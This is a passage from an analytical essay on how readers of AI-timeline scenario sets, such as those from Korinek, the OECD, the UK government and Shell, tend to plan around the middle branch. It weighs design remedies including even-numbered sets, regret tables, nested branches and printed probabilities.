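| Korinek, 2023 | Business as usual, AGI in 20 years, AGI in 5 years | AGI in 20 years | Business as usual |
| appliedAI Institute | Plateau, Continued Pace, Accelerated Pace | Continued Pace | Continued Pace |
| Korinek and colleagues, 2026 | Modest, substantial, extreme | Substantial | Modest, judging by jobs data |
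| UK government | Slowed, continued, taken off | Continued | Continued |
| OECD | Stalling, slowing, continuing, accelerating | None | Continuing |

Korinek's two sets are different because they describe the economy. Output and wages in rich countries have risen at a fairly steady pace over the past century, and economists want to know how far AI might move them off that pace. The recent past is therefore at the slow end of the scenarios. If officials treated Korinek's 20-year baseline as the forecast, they were not choosing the scenario most like the economy they knew. They could still have chosen it because it was labelled the baseline, or because they were extending the trend in AI itself. Korinek pointed out that the computing power used to train the most advanced systems had doubled every six months for a decade.

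Recent data also can't reliably show which scenario in the newest set is under way. Korinek and colleagues note that AI's effects on the job market have been fairly muted so far, even though its use has grown rapidly. They say this could mean that the economy is in the modest scenario or at the very beginning of a more extreme one. In their model, almost all of the difference between the three scenarios appears after 2027, so an official who wants to plan for whichever one looks like the present could find support for any of them in today's jobs data.

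### Has anyone planned on a middle AI branch?

Documented examples of officials or companies planning around the middle scenario in a set of AI timelines are hard to find. The clearest case of someone favouring a middle scenario is the appliedAI Institute, which wrote its own set and gave reasons for treating the middle one as the base case. This is not evidence about readers who had no such reasons.

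The IMF, which published Korinek's first set, does not appear to have adopted his baseline. In December 2025 it held a workshop and a scenario-planning exercise with a research initiative at the University of Virginia. The resulting note, *Global Economic and Financial Implications of AI*, argues for treating AI as a transition that matters for whole economies rather than an ordinary technology shock. It discusses policy across several scenarios of how AI spreads, as Korinek had recommended.

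The lack of known cases is weak evidence that the effect is rare, because cases may leave few traces. A budget officer who enters 2035 in a plan does not usually add that it was the second of three dates in a report. A company that plans for "steady progress" would look the same whether its managers had chosen a middle scenario, read a forecast or simply assumed that next year would resemble this one. The scenario sets are also new. The appliedAI Institute's has existed since March 2026 and Korinek's newest since September, so few plans based on either would be public yet.

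A convincing case would be a plan that names a timeline set and uses its middle branch without giving any other reason for the choice, especially if the paper that introduced the set had explicitly favoured a different branch. A researcher could start with public articles, speeches and policy papers that cite Korinek's 2023 article, and count how many present AGI in 20 years as his prediction, how many present five years as his prediction, and how many report all three scenarios. News articles would be especially worth checking, because journalists often have room for only one number.

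### An experiment with movable branches

Counting citations would show which branch people choose but not why. For that, an experimenter has to move the trend out of the middle. She could write five short descriptions of AI progress over the next three years, in the same style and at the same length: stalled, slower, same pace, faster and much faster. Each reader would see only some of them, assigned at random:

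| Version | Branches shown | Place of "same pace" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Stalled, slower, same pace | Fastest of three |
| B | Slower, same pace, faster | Middle of three |
| C | Same pace, faster, much faster | Slowest of three |
| D | Slower, same pace, faster, much faster | Second of four |

The number of readers who pick "same pace" in each version would be a misleading measure of the effect of position. Version A has no option for much faster progress, so readers who expect it would probably pick "same pace" as the nearest option. "Same pace" could then be picked most often when it is at the end of the range, even if position had no effect on anyone.

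It would be better to ask readers of all four versions the same open-ended question, without mentioning the branches, such as how long a task the best AI systems will be able to complete in three years. If readers only want the future to resemble the recent past, their average answer should be about the same in A, B and C. If they are drawn to the middle, the average should rise from A to C, because the middle branch describes faster progress in B than in A, and faster still in C.

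Such a rise could have other causes. Readers may reasonably suppose that the authors chose branches around their own best guess. To test this, the experimenter could tell half the readers, truthfully, that a computer had selected the branches at random. If those readers' answers still rose from A to C, they could not have been inferring the authors' opinion. Readers might also be averaging the branches instead of settling on the middle one. To test that, another version could keep B's slowest and middle branches but replace the fastest with a much faster one. This would change the average but not the middle branch. The two also differ in Korinek's newest set, at 17 and 8.3 per cent respectively.

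Version D adds a fourth branch, "much faster", to version B. Comparing the two would show whether readers expect faster progress when the top of the range moves up. Many readers might simply split between the two inner branches. If their answers to the common question spread out but their average barely changed, the even number of branches would have removed the single middle without much changing what people expect.

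To test the label separately, the experimenter could attach the word "baseline" to one branch at random, or to none, within each version. She should also shuffle the order of the branches on the page, since a reader may be drawn to the one printed in the middle whether or not it is the middle one in speed. She would also have to remove names such as "medium" and "moderate".

In the label test, the experimenter can reasonably compare which branch readers choose when they all see the same three. If the label "baseline" had as large an effect as the middle position had in Simonson's studies, raising a branch's share from 40 to 57.5 per cent, she would need about 125 readers with the label and 125 without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect by the usual statistical standard. For an effect half as large, she would need about 500 in each group. Several hundred officials would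 be enough to detect a large effect of the label, but not to test every combination of label, position and number of branches.

Each reader should also answer a planning question, such as which year a ministry should use in its budget. If the version a reader saw changed the budget year but not the forecast, readers would be using the middle branch as a compromise between serious mistakes, and printing probabilities beside the branches might not make much difference. If it changed both, readers would be drawing conclusions about AI from the layout. In a separate survey a week earlier, the experimenter could ask how quickly each person thought AI had improved over the past year, because what an engineer calls "same pace" an official may call "much faster".

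The best subjects would be officials who plan schools, tax revenue or energy supply, and some should decide in groups, as they would at work. A group member may point out that nobody has given a reason for choosing the middle scenario, or the group may settle on it because everyone finds it acceptable.

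## Sets built without a middle branch

Authors writing a timeline set this year cannot wait for such an experiment. If they worry that readers will take the middle branch as the forecast, their simplest option is to leave it out. They can write an even number of branches, describe two opposed worlds, or vary several things at once so that the scenarios no longer form a line. The use of RCP8.5 has already shown that readers still look for a forecast when there is no middle scenario, so a set without one has to be judged by which scenario they choose instead.

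### Four speeds of progress

The OECD's set of February 2026 has four scenarios on a single axis, the speed of AI progress. Each one comes with a description of AI in 2030 and a rule for extending the trend in the length of task that AI can complete:

| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | Rule for task length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Progress Stalls | Do many tasks that take people hours, but need detailed prompting and checking | Doubles once more, then stays there |
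| Progress Slows | Do clearly defined tasks that take people hours or days | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last |
| Progress Continues | Do many professional tasks on a computer that might take people a month | Keeps doubling at the current rate |
| Progress Accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive tasks | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last |

The OECD built the scenarios from published research, expert interviews, foresight exercises and these extrapolations. It doesn't explain in its description of the method why it built four, so it may not have chosen an even number to avoid a middle scenario. It assigns no probabilities because it considers the path of AI too uncertain.

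This set has no middle scenario, but the education ministry official can still aim somewhere between Progress Slows and Progress Continues, which are further apart than their names suggest. If the first doubling takes seven months and the OECD's rules then apply for five years, the tasks AI can complete become twice as long in Progress Stalls, about 28 times as long in Progress Slows, 380 times in Progress Continues and more than 300,000 times in Progress Accelerates. The last figure is not a prediction, because the OECD stops extrapolating at tasks of one month, beyond which it thinks the measure breaks down. If the official averages 28 and 380, she gets about 200 times, and if she goes halfway in doublings, she gets about 100, but no scenario in the set describes either future.

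It may still be reasonable to look for a forecast in the inner two scenarios. Interviewers asked nine specialists in computer science and robotics what performance they expected from AI by 2030, and the answers matched those two, Progress Slows and Progress Continues. The questions did not mention the scenarios, so their order cannot have drawn the experts towards the middle. But the OECD also used the interviews to build the set, and writers who know what their experts expect will naturally place the extreme scenarios on either side of it. The experts also had little confidence in their predictions, and all of them considered a wide range of outcomes plausible.

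A set with an even number of scenarios can also gain a middle if readers dismiss one of them. In the OECD's slowest scenario, Progress Stalls, AI in 2030 can complete software tasks of about four hours half the time. The OECD published its set in February 2026, using information up to October 2025. The UK government cites METR's figure of 12 hours for that February, so on this measure AI had already passed the slowest scenario. A reader who dismisses Progress Stalls has three scenarios left, with Progress Continues in the middle. If she dismisses Progress Accelerates instead, the middle is Progress Slows.

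Ruling out a stall altogether would be too hasty. Software is one of the areas where AI has improved fastest, and progress could still stop at a higher level than the OECD assumed. The OECD could restate the stall scenario from today's level, which would make all four scenarios plausible again, at least for a while.

The OECD adds two variants to each scenario, which show how much an official would miss by knowing only the scenario's place on a single axis. In one variant of Progress Stalls, AI gets better at mathematics and coding but cannot combine tasks into a longer job. In the other, it can reliably do simple jobs on a computer. Overall progress has stalled in both, but a mathematics teacher would probably notice the first more, and school office staff the second.

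### Two contrasting worlds

Shell switched to pairs of scenarios in 1989. The first pair was "Sustainable World", in which countries cooperate on environmental problems, and "Global Mercantilism", in which they form rival trade blocs. In the 1992 pair, markets and trade open up in "New Frontiers", while people resist these changes in "Barricades". The scenarios in each pair differ in how countries and their citizens behave, so a manager who wanted to plan for a midpoint would first have to define it.

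A planner who needs an oil price or a level of energy demand can still get a middle value by averaging the numbers from the two scenarios, as Wack feared. The average may be a sensible hedge, but he no longer has an explanation for it. If demand is high in one scenario because trade is booming and low in the other because trade has collapsed, he can't tell from the average what trade is doing.

Readers may also treat the scenario they like better as the forecast. In 2008 Shell published "Scramble", in which governments rush to secure energy for themselves, and "Blueprints", in which local efforts to deal with energy and pollution grow into wider cooperation. Shell's chief executive, Jeroen van der Veer, broke with the company's habit of neutrality and publicly preferred Blueprints. He meant that Blueprints would be the better outcome, but an employee could easily have heard a forecast, or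 at least an instruction to plan for it.

AI has its own well-known pair, although nobody designed it as a set. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, an almost month-by-month story in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon far surpasses people. In the same month the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, which argued that AI would change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because people and organisations adopt new methods slowly. Each group was arguing for its own view of the future, whereas Shell's planners wrote both scenarios in each pair to test plans.

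If the official reads both and decides that the truth must lie in between, she has to invent a date for Narayanan and Kapoor, who give none for AGI. If she picks 2055, the average with 2027 is 2041. Neither work contains an argument for 2041. The two groups disagree about whether AI can speed up its own development and whether slow adoption limits its effects, and she could learn more by asking which group is right. If AI research accelerates sharply, AGI is likely to arrive well before 2041. If it doesn't, *AI 2027* gives her no reason to bring the later date forward.

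She might not settle on a view in between. She might instead follow whichever work fitted the latest news, as the participants in Goodwin's forecasting experiment seemed to do.

### One detailed story

*AI 2027* also shows how readers can take a single detailed path as the forecast. It follows one sequence of events until it forks near the end into a "race" and a "slowdown", and it has a year in its title. Many readers took 2027 as the date by which the authors expected superhuman AI. The authors later explained that when they published, they considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median dates were somewhat later.

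Both statements can be true, because the most likely date in a lopsided forecast can come well before the median. A reader who took *AI 2027* as its authors' central expectation was therefore wrong, but was right that they had not picked the year just to test plans. The explanation would have helped most if it had appeared beside the title from the start.

Authors accept this risk because a single story has advantages. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, had used the same form in 2021 for *What 2026 looks like*. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, drew on that earlier story when it designed its own scenarios, because the story's detail suggested what to track, such as the supply of computing power and competition between AI developers. An author who describes events month by month also has to say what causes them, which a short summary of a "fast" branch can leave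 out. But a reader who finds the causes convincing will probably find the date convincing too.

### Six uncertainties and five scenarios

The scenarios in the UK government's June 2026 set differ in much more than speed. They start from six uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who has access to it, whether it remains secure, how widely people use it, how many workers it replaces and how far countries cooperate. Even with only two possible outcomes for each, there would be 64 combinations. When officials built the first version in 2023, they had five uncertainties and 32 combinations. They removed the combinations whose outcomes made no sense together, which left 13, and experts voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative.

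The new version also has five scenarios, which the UK government groups by speed:

| Scenario | AI progress | Jobs | Security |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow Burn | Slowed | Losses mainly in junior and routine roles | Most harms contained |
| Open Frontier | Slowed | Considerable losses | Many harms not contained |
| Augmented Growth | Continued | Some losses, many new roles | Mostly secure, with shared standards |
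| Transformation Economy | Continued | Large losses in office and other mental work | Generally safe |
| Take-Off | Taken off | Unemployment above recession levels | AI with hidden goals controls critical systems |

In the two scenarios at the middle speed, AI can do most of what a remote worker does. In Augmented Growth, around half of businesses use it, people stay involved in most tasks, and most workers' real wages rise. In Transformation Economy, most businesses adopt it faster than they have adopted any earlier technology. Spending falls because so many people lose work, and much of the profit goes to AI companies abroad. An official convinced that progress will continue at its present pace still does not know whether to expect a boom or a slump. This is the best feature of the design, because she has to think about more than timing.

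Augmented Growth is nevertheless third of the five scenarios. It is also the most comfortable, and its scores on the six uncertainties form the most balanced shape on the government's charts. The government added it to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities, which is a fair aim because the other scenarios contain a good deal of trouble. But a reader who picks the middle scenario now gets an economic boom with mostly secure AI, and may consider it the moderate choice.

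The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) deliberately left out any largely benign future, because the planners wanted every scenario to contain problems for policymakers to solve. The scenarios are also not listed in order of capability. Their capability scores, on a scale of 1 to 5, run 5, 4, 3, 5 and 1. A reader looking for the middle could therefore land on either of two scenarios. The third in the list, "AI 'Wild West'", describes a flood of AI-enabled crime, while the one with the median score of 4, "AI Disrupts the Workforce", describes an angry public facing automation.

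The 2026 scenarios range from slow to fast AI progress, so readers can easily place them on a single scale. The Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026), a news article for public officials, introduces them as a range from progress slowing to progress taking off. That summary is accurate, and a news article has little room for six uncertainties. It also suits the scenarios because the government generally assumes that more capable AI leads to more use of AI, although it warns that the two could diverge. The more closely the uncertainties move together, the less adding more of them prevents the scenarios from falling along a single scale.

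An annex describes the slowed, continued and taken-off trajectories without the rest of the scenarios and suggests that policymakers can use them on their own. Anyone who does so has three trajectories on a single axis, with the current trend in the middle. An education official would find the annex convenient because it is much shorter than five full narratives.

The government gives no probabilities for the scenarios, which it places outside the scope of its work. People often start from equal shares when they weigh a list of possibilities, and a reader who did so here would give each of the five scenarios 20 per cent. That makes 40 per cent for slower progress, 40 for continued progress and 20 for a take-off. These totals depend only on how many scenarios were written for each speed. If the set had included a second take-off scenario, in which AI stays under control, the take-off share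 would have been 33 per cent.

In the foreword, the government's chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, hopes that departments will use the set as "a shared baseline" for thinking about AI, meaning a common starting point made up of all five scenarios. The OECD also calls its range of four a baseline. But Korinek's 20-year scenario and the appliedAI Institute's Continued Pace, each a single scenario, have also been called baselines, so an official who hears that the government has an "AI baseline" may reasonably ask which scenario it is.

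### What one department did with the set

The UK report includes a rare account of how planners used AI scenarios, in a case study by the Department of Health and Social Care. The planners used Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off rather than choosing a middle scenario. They extended each one further into the future and examined what it would mean for patients, staff, the health system and social care. They also interviewed clinicians, regulators and people in the AI industry, partly to find out whether the scenarios were credible.

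The department left out both slow scenarios because it assumed that AI would be highly capable. It argued that the important questions for health and social care are how Britain uses and governs such systems, and whether it builds its own or depends on foreign suppliers. This is a defensible way to narrow a broad set of scenarios, but the exercise therefore did not test health policy against a future in which AI disappoints. In Slow Burn, for example, hospitals might have paid for systems that still need constant supervision.

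With two of the five scenarios gone, Transformation Economy is the middle of the remaining three. The department gives no sign of having favoured it, and asking the same questions about all three makes favouritism less likely. But readers who see only the department's version will see a different middle scenario from readers who see all five. Designers can't control which scenario is in the middle once users make their own selection from the published set.

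The case study is also favourable, since the scenario writers chose to publish it. Other departments may have skimmed the summary and planned for continued progress, and nobody would have written a case study about them.

### Scenarios with two endings

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* gives each of its five core scenarios two endings, to keep readers from settling on one outcome even after they have chosen a scenario. The scenarios differ in how fast AI improves and how far a single actor dominates its development. In "Plateau", for example, a shortage of good training data is holding AI back by 2026, and in 2027 the leading company makes a last attempt with a huge training run. In one ending, "A bright winter", the run disappoints, investors leave, and AI becomes a cheap, useful tool that people have time to adapt to. In the other, "Decentralised mayhem", the run succeeds.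 A rival then releases a similar system for anyone to download, researchers strip out its safeguards, and criminals use it for a wave of automated attacks.

An official who picks Plateau as the cautious choice therefore still faces two possible endings. A plan that relies on a quiet decade would fail in the second, where the plateau turns out to be temporary. Because the endings share their first two years, she can also see that the result of one training run would indicate which one she was heading for.

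The Centre for Future Generations chose its scenarios in a way that makes counting them a poor guide to what is likely. It began with 25 factors and reduced them to nine, such as whether AI can greatly speed up AI research and whether powerful models are free to download. With a yes or no for each, nine factors give 512 combinations. The Centre discarded those that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy and grouped the rest into about ten types. It left out futures in which powerful downloadable models cause no large-scale harm, explaining that misuse matters more to policymakers, not that harmless futures are unlikely. If most of the endings look alarming, this is partly because the Centre selected for decisions that governments would find hard.

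When five scenarios are plotted on a chart, one can still be nearest the centre. The paper version of the Centre for Future Generations' scenarios plots speed on the vertical axis and concentration on the horizontal, with a warning that the positions are approximate, so readers should not make much of small differences. Readers are more likely to remember one ending out of ten, probably the most pleasant or the most frightening, than to take the central scenario as the forecast. Wack found six scenarios too many for Shell's managers, and an official with a budget to finish may stop after the first two in the list, which starts with Plateau.

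It is also the scenario in the set closest to no great change, although the Centre for Future Generations says that none of its scenarios is business as usual, because even today's AI can transform work and culture once people use it widely. Readers who want the future to resemble the present will find less that suits them in this set than in most. Some may reject the whole set for that reason, as Wack expected of managers who were offered only alien worlds.

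For schools, a simpler design with two axes may be more useful. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) combines the advance of AI with the development of people's skills to produce four scenarios for 2030. In "Supercharged Progress", AI makes exponential breakthroughs and people are widely prepared to use it. The education official is partly responsible for people's skills, since better-trained teachers help to prepare the workforce. She can therefore ask how to move from a worse scenario to a better one at the same speed of AI progress. But to decide when to spend the money, she will still want to know how fast AI is advancing, and the matrix has only two options for that, more progress or less, with no middle one.

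### Three worlds that do not form a line

Shell's planners returned to three scenarios in 2025, in a set about energy security and AI. In "Surge", AI raises productivity and drives strong economic growth. In "Archipelagos", countries put their own security first and trade less freely. For "Horizon", the modellers started from the goal of net-zero emissions by 2050 and worked backwards to find what it would take. The Centre for Future Generations took the set as a model for combining detailed calculations with stories, and noted that it traces how geopolitics and scarce resources affect the adoption of new technology.

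The scenarios address different questions, so none is halfway between the others the way $30 is between $20 and $40. This approach is close to what Wack recommended, and it shows that a set of three need not have a middle. But authors have to find three distinct causes, which is harder than changing a growth rate.

A timeline set could follow the same pattern. In one scenario, AI takes over much of AI research and improves very quickly. In another, a serious accident leads governments to restrict the most powerful systems. In the last, AI keeps improving, but employers cannot rely on it enough to hand over whole jobs. An official reading these would have three developments to watch for and no reason to see the accident as a compromise between the other two.

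Then the official opens the budget form, where she has to enter the year when AI will do most office work. Suppose the authors have put this at 2029 in the scenario with automated research, 2037 in the one with unreliable AI and 2048 in the one with the accident. The scenarios are now in order again, with unreliable AI in the middle. A different one might have been in the middle if she had needed to enter the risk of a serious accident. If the authors gave no dates, she would have to supply her own, and she would probably know less about the subject than they do.

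A manager may also put Horizon aside as an aspiration and treat the other two scenarios as the real possibilities, because Shell's modellers began with the result they wanted to reach. Many readers of the climate pathways seem to have done this with the three lower RCPs. Readers could also dismiss an AI timeline scenario in which governments successfully slow AI down, even if its authors thought it quite likely.

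### Remedies and remaining risks

Most of the support for these designs comes from people who build scenarios. In the comparison below, "evidence" means an experiment or a documented case, however small, and "judgement" means practitioners' experience. "Inference" means a risk that follows from the design, without support from either.

| Design | Remedy | Basis | Remaining risk | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
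| Even number on one axis | No single branch in the centre | Judgement | Readers adopt an outer branch | Evidence: use of RCP8.5 |
| Even number on one axis | No single branch in the centre | Judgement | Readers retreat to the inner two | Judgement |
| Two contrasting worlds | No third world to settle on | Judgement | Readers split the difference | Judgement |
| Two contrasting worlds | No third world to settle on | Judgement | Readers follow the latest news | Evidence: experiment on product demand |
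| One detailed story | No rival branches to rank | Inference | Readers take its date as the forecast | Evidence: informal, from the reception of *AI 2027* |
| Several uncertainties | Different outcomes at the same speed | Judgement | Readers put the scenarios back in order of speed | Evidence: one news article |
| Two endings per scenario | Choosing a scenario does not settle the outcome | Judgement | Readers remember only one ending | Inference |
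| Three different worlds | No common scale | Judgement | Readers rank the worlds by date | Inference |

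## Sets that keep a middle branch but change how it is used

Authors can also keep three dates but change how readers use them, as Shell's planners did in 1973. Their main scenarios had a disruption of the oil supply coming soon, and two others delayed it by 5 and 15 years. The five-year delay was the middle branch by date, but the planners did not want anyone at Shell to plan for it.

### Shell's phantom scenarios

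By 1973 Wack and his team were sure that oil prices would rise rapidly during the decade, though they did not know how soon or how far. Shell's executives had little wish to hear this, because the economy was growing faster than at any time since the Korean War and the company had done well by expanding. They were reluctant to stop building refineries and tankers. The planners therefore wrote two "phantom" scenarios that matched the executives' optimism, although they considered both illusions. Wack thought the disruption could be delayed only if someone found another Middle East's worth of oil in a place that could spend the revenue, or if the consuming countries seized control of the producers, and he ruled out both.

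The planners used the phantoms to measure regret, which is the loss from a plan in a given branch minus the loss from the best plan for that branch. They wanted to know how large Shell's regret would be if it prepared for a disruption that did not come for years.

They based the delays on Shell's own investments. A new oil facility typically took 5 years to come into service and 15 to pay off. If Shell cancelled a refinery in 1973, it would lose little if the disruption came in 1978, because the refinery would only just have opened. But if the disruption came in 1988, Shell would have given up a sound investment, since the refinery would have paid for itself by then. The disruption actually came in the autumn of 1973.

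A timeline set could use dates of this kind. If the education ministry needs 4 years to design new teacher training and 12 to put every teacher through it, delays of 4 and 12 years are worth examining, whatever anyone expects of AI in 2035. Finding these dates takes little more than a few meetings with the people who run the training. But the set suits only one organisation, because a tax authority or a hospital has different lead times. It also needs authors as confident as Wack, because writers who call the two later dates phantoms have named the early one as their forecast, and few writers on AI would want to do that.

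### The regret of a middle plan

A planner can also use regret to check whether the middle date is a good one to plan for. The losses below are invented and combine wasted money with harm to pupils. The probabilities come from the earlier lognormal example.

| Plan | Short (24.4%) | Medium (45.1%) | Long (30.5%) | Expected loss | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prepare now | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3.1 | 4 |
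| Prepare for the medium date | 10 | 1 | 2 | 3.5 | 8 |
| Wait | 14 | 7 | 0 | 6.6 | 12 |

A plan's expected loss is the average of its three losses, weighted by probability. For preparing now, it is 0.244 × 2 + 0.451 × 3 + 0.305 × 4, or 3.1. To find the largest regret, the official compares each loss with the smallest one in its column. Preparing for the medium date loses 10 in the short branch, where preparing now would have lost 2, so its regret there is 8.

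Preparing now beats preparing for the medium date on both measures, even though the latter is the best plan in the most likely branch. Starting late does a lot of damage if AI comes early, compared with the small waste of starting early if AI comes late.

The choice between these two plans depends only on the probability of the short branch. Preparing now lowers the loss by 8 in the short branch and raises it by 2 in each of the others, so it has the lower expected loss whenever the short branch is more than 20 per cent likely. Whether the medium branch is more likely than the long one makes no difference. The official has been trying to work out which date is most likely, but she doesn't need to know that to make this decision.

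A smaller loss in the short branch could reverse the result. If an emergency programme could train teachers quickly enough that the medium plan lost only 5 in that branch, the plan's expected loss would fall to 2.3 and its largest regret to 3, making it the better choice on both measures. If it lost between 6 and about 8, it would do better on average but worse in its worst case, and the ministry would have to decide which mattered more.

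The largest regret ignores probability, so it depends heavily on which branches the authors include. Without the short branch, the largest regrets in the table would be 4, 2 and 6, and the medium plan would be best. An author could reverse that result by adding an early branch that hardly anyone believes in. Expected loss is much less sensitive to an unlikely branch, but it requires someone to assign probabilities to the branches.

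Any ministry can build a table like this with a spreadsheet and nine estimates, though the estimates are hard to make. Finance staff can probably cost a wasted training course, but they will struggle to put a number on the harm of teaching pupils the wrong things for a year.

### Branches read as "at least this fast"

Another approach is to make each branch include the faster ones. "AI arrives by 2035" also covers arrival in 2028. In the lognormal example, the chance of arrival is 24 per cent within 3 years and 70 per cent within 10. A reader who takes the middle branch as the forecast still has to allow for an early arrival, because that branch includes it.

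The appliedAI Institute describes its three projections as mutually exclusive, but it sorts its advice in this nested way. It lists 33 measures for Europe and labels each one by where it applies:

| Label | Branches | Measures | An example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No regret | All three | 20 | Redesign exams so that they still work when pupils have AI |
| Conditional (95%) | Continued Pace and Accelerated Pace | 8 | Build new courses of study around AI, alongside the traditional ones |
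| P3-Only (45%) | Accelerated Pace | 5 | Plan emergency retraining for sudden, severe job losses |

None of the measures applies only to Continued Pace, although the institute considers that branch the most likely. An official who adopted that branch would take 28 measures, 20 of which would have been worth taking anyway.

The labels are also steadier than the ranking of the branches. A shift of 3 points from Continued Pace to Accelerated Pace would put Accelerated Pace ahead, but it would only raise the 45 per cent label to 48. The 95 per cent label would stay the same because it covers both branches. Hardly any decision about a measure should change as a result.

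Nesting works only if faster progress adds to what people need to do. Some measures, such as long courses in how to use today's AI tools, may be worth taking only if progress is slow, and none of the labels fits them. The institute counts a platform for retraining workers among its no-regret measures. But in its Accelerated Pace scenario, change outruns every institution's ability to retrain people, so some of the money spent on the platform could be wasted.

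"No regret" measures can still be expensive, and few governments could start 20 at once, though the institute helps by listing them in order of urgency. A hurried reader may also treat the 20 as the whole programme and so prepare only for Plateau, the 5 per cent branch, whose measures the institute calls "the absolute minimum response required". Nesting may therefore lead readers to adopt the minimum instead of the middle, though this is a guess about readers. Sorting the measures takes a lot of expert work, but the institute has published its list for anyone to use, and a small ministry could adapt the parts on education.

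### Whether to print probabilities

Many scenario writers refuse to publish probabilities like the institute's. Climate scientists argued about this in *Nature* in 2001, the year after the IPCC published its 40 emissions scenarios without saying which were likely. In May the Stanford climate scientist Stephen Schneider argued for probabilities in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (Schneider 2001), writing that anyone who wants to combat global warming must first assess how likely it is. In July Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001) argued in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* that researchers should instead study all the potential outcomes and not try to guess the most likely one. Nakicenovic had led the IPCC's work on the 40 scenarios.

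The IPCC (2007) later set out the reasons for and against assigning probabilities. Supporters say that if experts do not supply them, decision-makers inevitably will, without the techniques experts use to control well-known biases. The education official did this with 2035.

Opponents reply that climate change involves deep uncertainty, meaning people do not know, or do not agree on, how the system works. Experts' probabilities may then misrepresent the kind of uncertainty involved. Nobody can check a 45 per cent chance of advanced AI by some date against thousands of past cases, as weather forecasters have done with their chances of rain, even though the two kinds of percentage look alike.

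Both sides have a point, and much of their disagreement is about which mistake is worse. A printed probability will mislead readers if the writer has no view about which branch is likelier. But most people who write AI timelines do have a view, and if they leave it out, readers have to guess it. Writers who don't trust their own percentages can still rank the branches by likelihood. Korinek gave each scenario "more than 10 per cent", which doesn't rank them.

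Experiments on how people read numerical ranges offer only hints. They suggest that a best estimate can guide readers, though many of Johnson and Slovic's respondents believed the highest figure even when they knew the likeliest one. The participants also weren't reading three scenarios with a probability beside each. A printed probability will probably help most when the middle branch is not the likeliest, because it contradicts what readers would have assumed. When the middle branch is the likeliest, readers may remember its 45 per cent and forget the 24 per cent chance of something much sooner.

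Authors who publish a probability have to spend time explaining it, updating it and putting up with critics who quote it after it turns out badly. An institute with permanent staff can do this more easily than two academics writing a single article.

### Weights from a separate forecast

*Scenario Synthesis and Macroeconomic Risk* (Adrian, Giannone and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to weight scenarios without asking their authors to guess the weights. It starts from the observation that central banks and similar institutions usually publish a measure of uncertainty for the baseline only and give each alternative as a single set of figures. A reader who sees a range around one scenario and none around the others could easily conclude that only the baseline is a serious forecast.

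Their method needs a separate statistical forecast that gives a probability to every possible outcome, such as each rate of economic growth. They turn each alternative scenario into a full spread of outcomes by adjusting the baseline's spread as little as they can until it fits the scenario's figures. Then they mix the spreads:

f(y) = α₀p₀(y) + α₁p₁(y) + … + αⱼpⱼ(y)

Here y is the outcome, p₀ is the baseline's probability distribution, the other p's are the alternatives' distributions, and the α's are weights that add up to one. Adrian and colleagues choose the weights that make the mixture hardest to tell apart from the statistical forecast. They imagine drawing one outcome from either the mixture or the forecast, with equal chances, and guessing which it came from. If the two are identical, no method of guessing can do better than a coin toss, which is wrong half the time. The best weights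 bring the error rate as close to one half as possible.

They also add an artificial "backstop" scenario with a wide spread. If it receives a lot of weight, the written scenarios have left out outcomes to which the statistical forecast gives meaningful probability. They tried the method on Federal Reserve staff forecasts from December 2007 and December 2018 and found that both sets lacked a very bad outcome. The 2007 set covered growth in 2008, the year of the financial crisis.

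Someone could weight an AI timeline set against the Metaculus forecast in the same way. The weights would show readers which branch that forecast favours, and the authors could tell from a heavy backstop that their three stories had missed something. But the weights can only be as good as the forecast. Statisticians have decades of data on economic growth but no earlier arrivals of advanced AI to study, so Grubler and Nakicenovic's objection would apply to the Metaculus forecast instead. The method also needs specialists. Central banks employ them, and a research institute could hire one, but an education ministry would have to rely on someone else's weights.

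### A window in place of branches

An author can also publish a range of years instead of branches. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a report from RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, concludes that AGI could plausibly emerge between 2030 and 2040, or potentially earlier. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically useful cognitive work.

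They reviewed existing forecasts, then checked whether the supply of training data, computing power or new algorithms would clearly stop progress before AI reached that level. They found no single obstacle that would make further rapid progress implausible. They conclude that near-term AGI is "plausible enough to warrant significant attention" from European policymakers, but do not claim that it is likely by any particular date or that the forecasts are precise enough to give a narrow range of dates. They then treat near-term AGI as a working scenario and ask how it would change the balance of power between countries and how ready Europe would be.

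A window suits this purpose well because Negele and colleagues want the president of the European Commission to order a report on preparedness, which she can do without choosing a year. They also quote the president, Ursula von der Leyen, who said in 2025 that when the EU negotiated its current budget, people thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050. She then said, "Now we expect this to happen already next year." Anyone planning for a single date would have had to bring it forward by more than twenty years between one budget and the next.

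But many people who see only a range assume the, central values are the most likely. The midpoint of 2030 to 2040 is 2035, the year the education official chose from her three dates. People summarizing the window can also easily drop the phrase "or potentially earlier."

The later limit is also open to question. Negele and colleagues cite a 2023 review by the research institute Epoch AI that combined two kinds of forecast for a similar level of AI. The median was in the mid-2040s for forecasts based on people's judgement and between 2080 and 2090 for those based on explicit models. Both are later than the 2030 to 2040 window. Negele and colleagues point out that the review predates much recent progress, and they offer the window as a plausible period, not as one that contains a stated share of the probability. Still, a reader cannot tell from the window how likely they think AGI is to arrive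 after 2040. They could add a percentage, but that would raise the dispute over printing probabilities again.

Of these methods, a window takes the least work to publish, because it needs only one sentence once the research is done. It is enough for a government deciding whether to start preparing, but it is little help to an official who must enter a year in a budget.

### Starting from the plan

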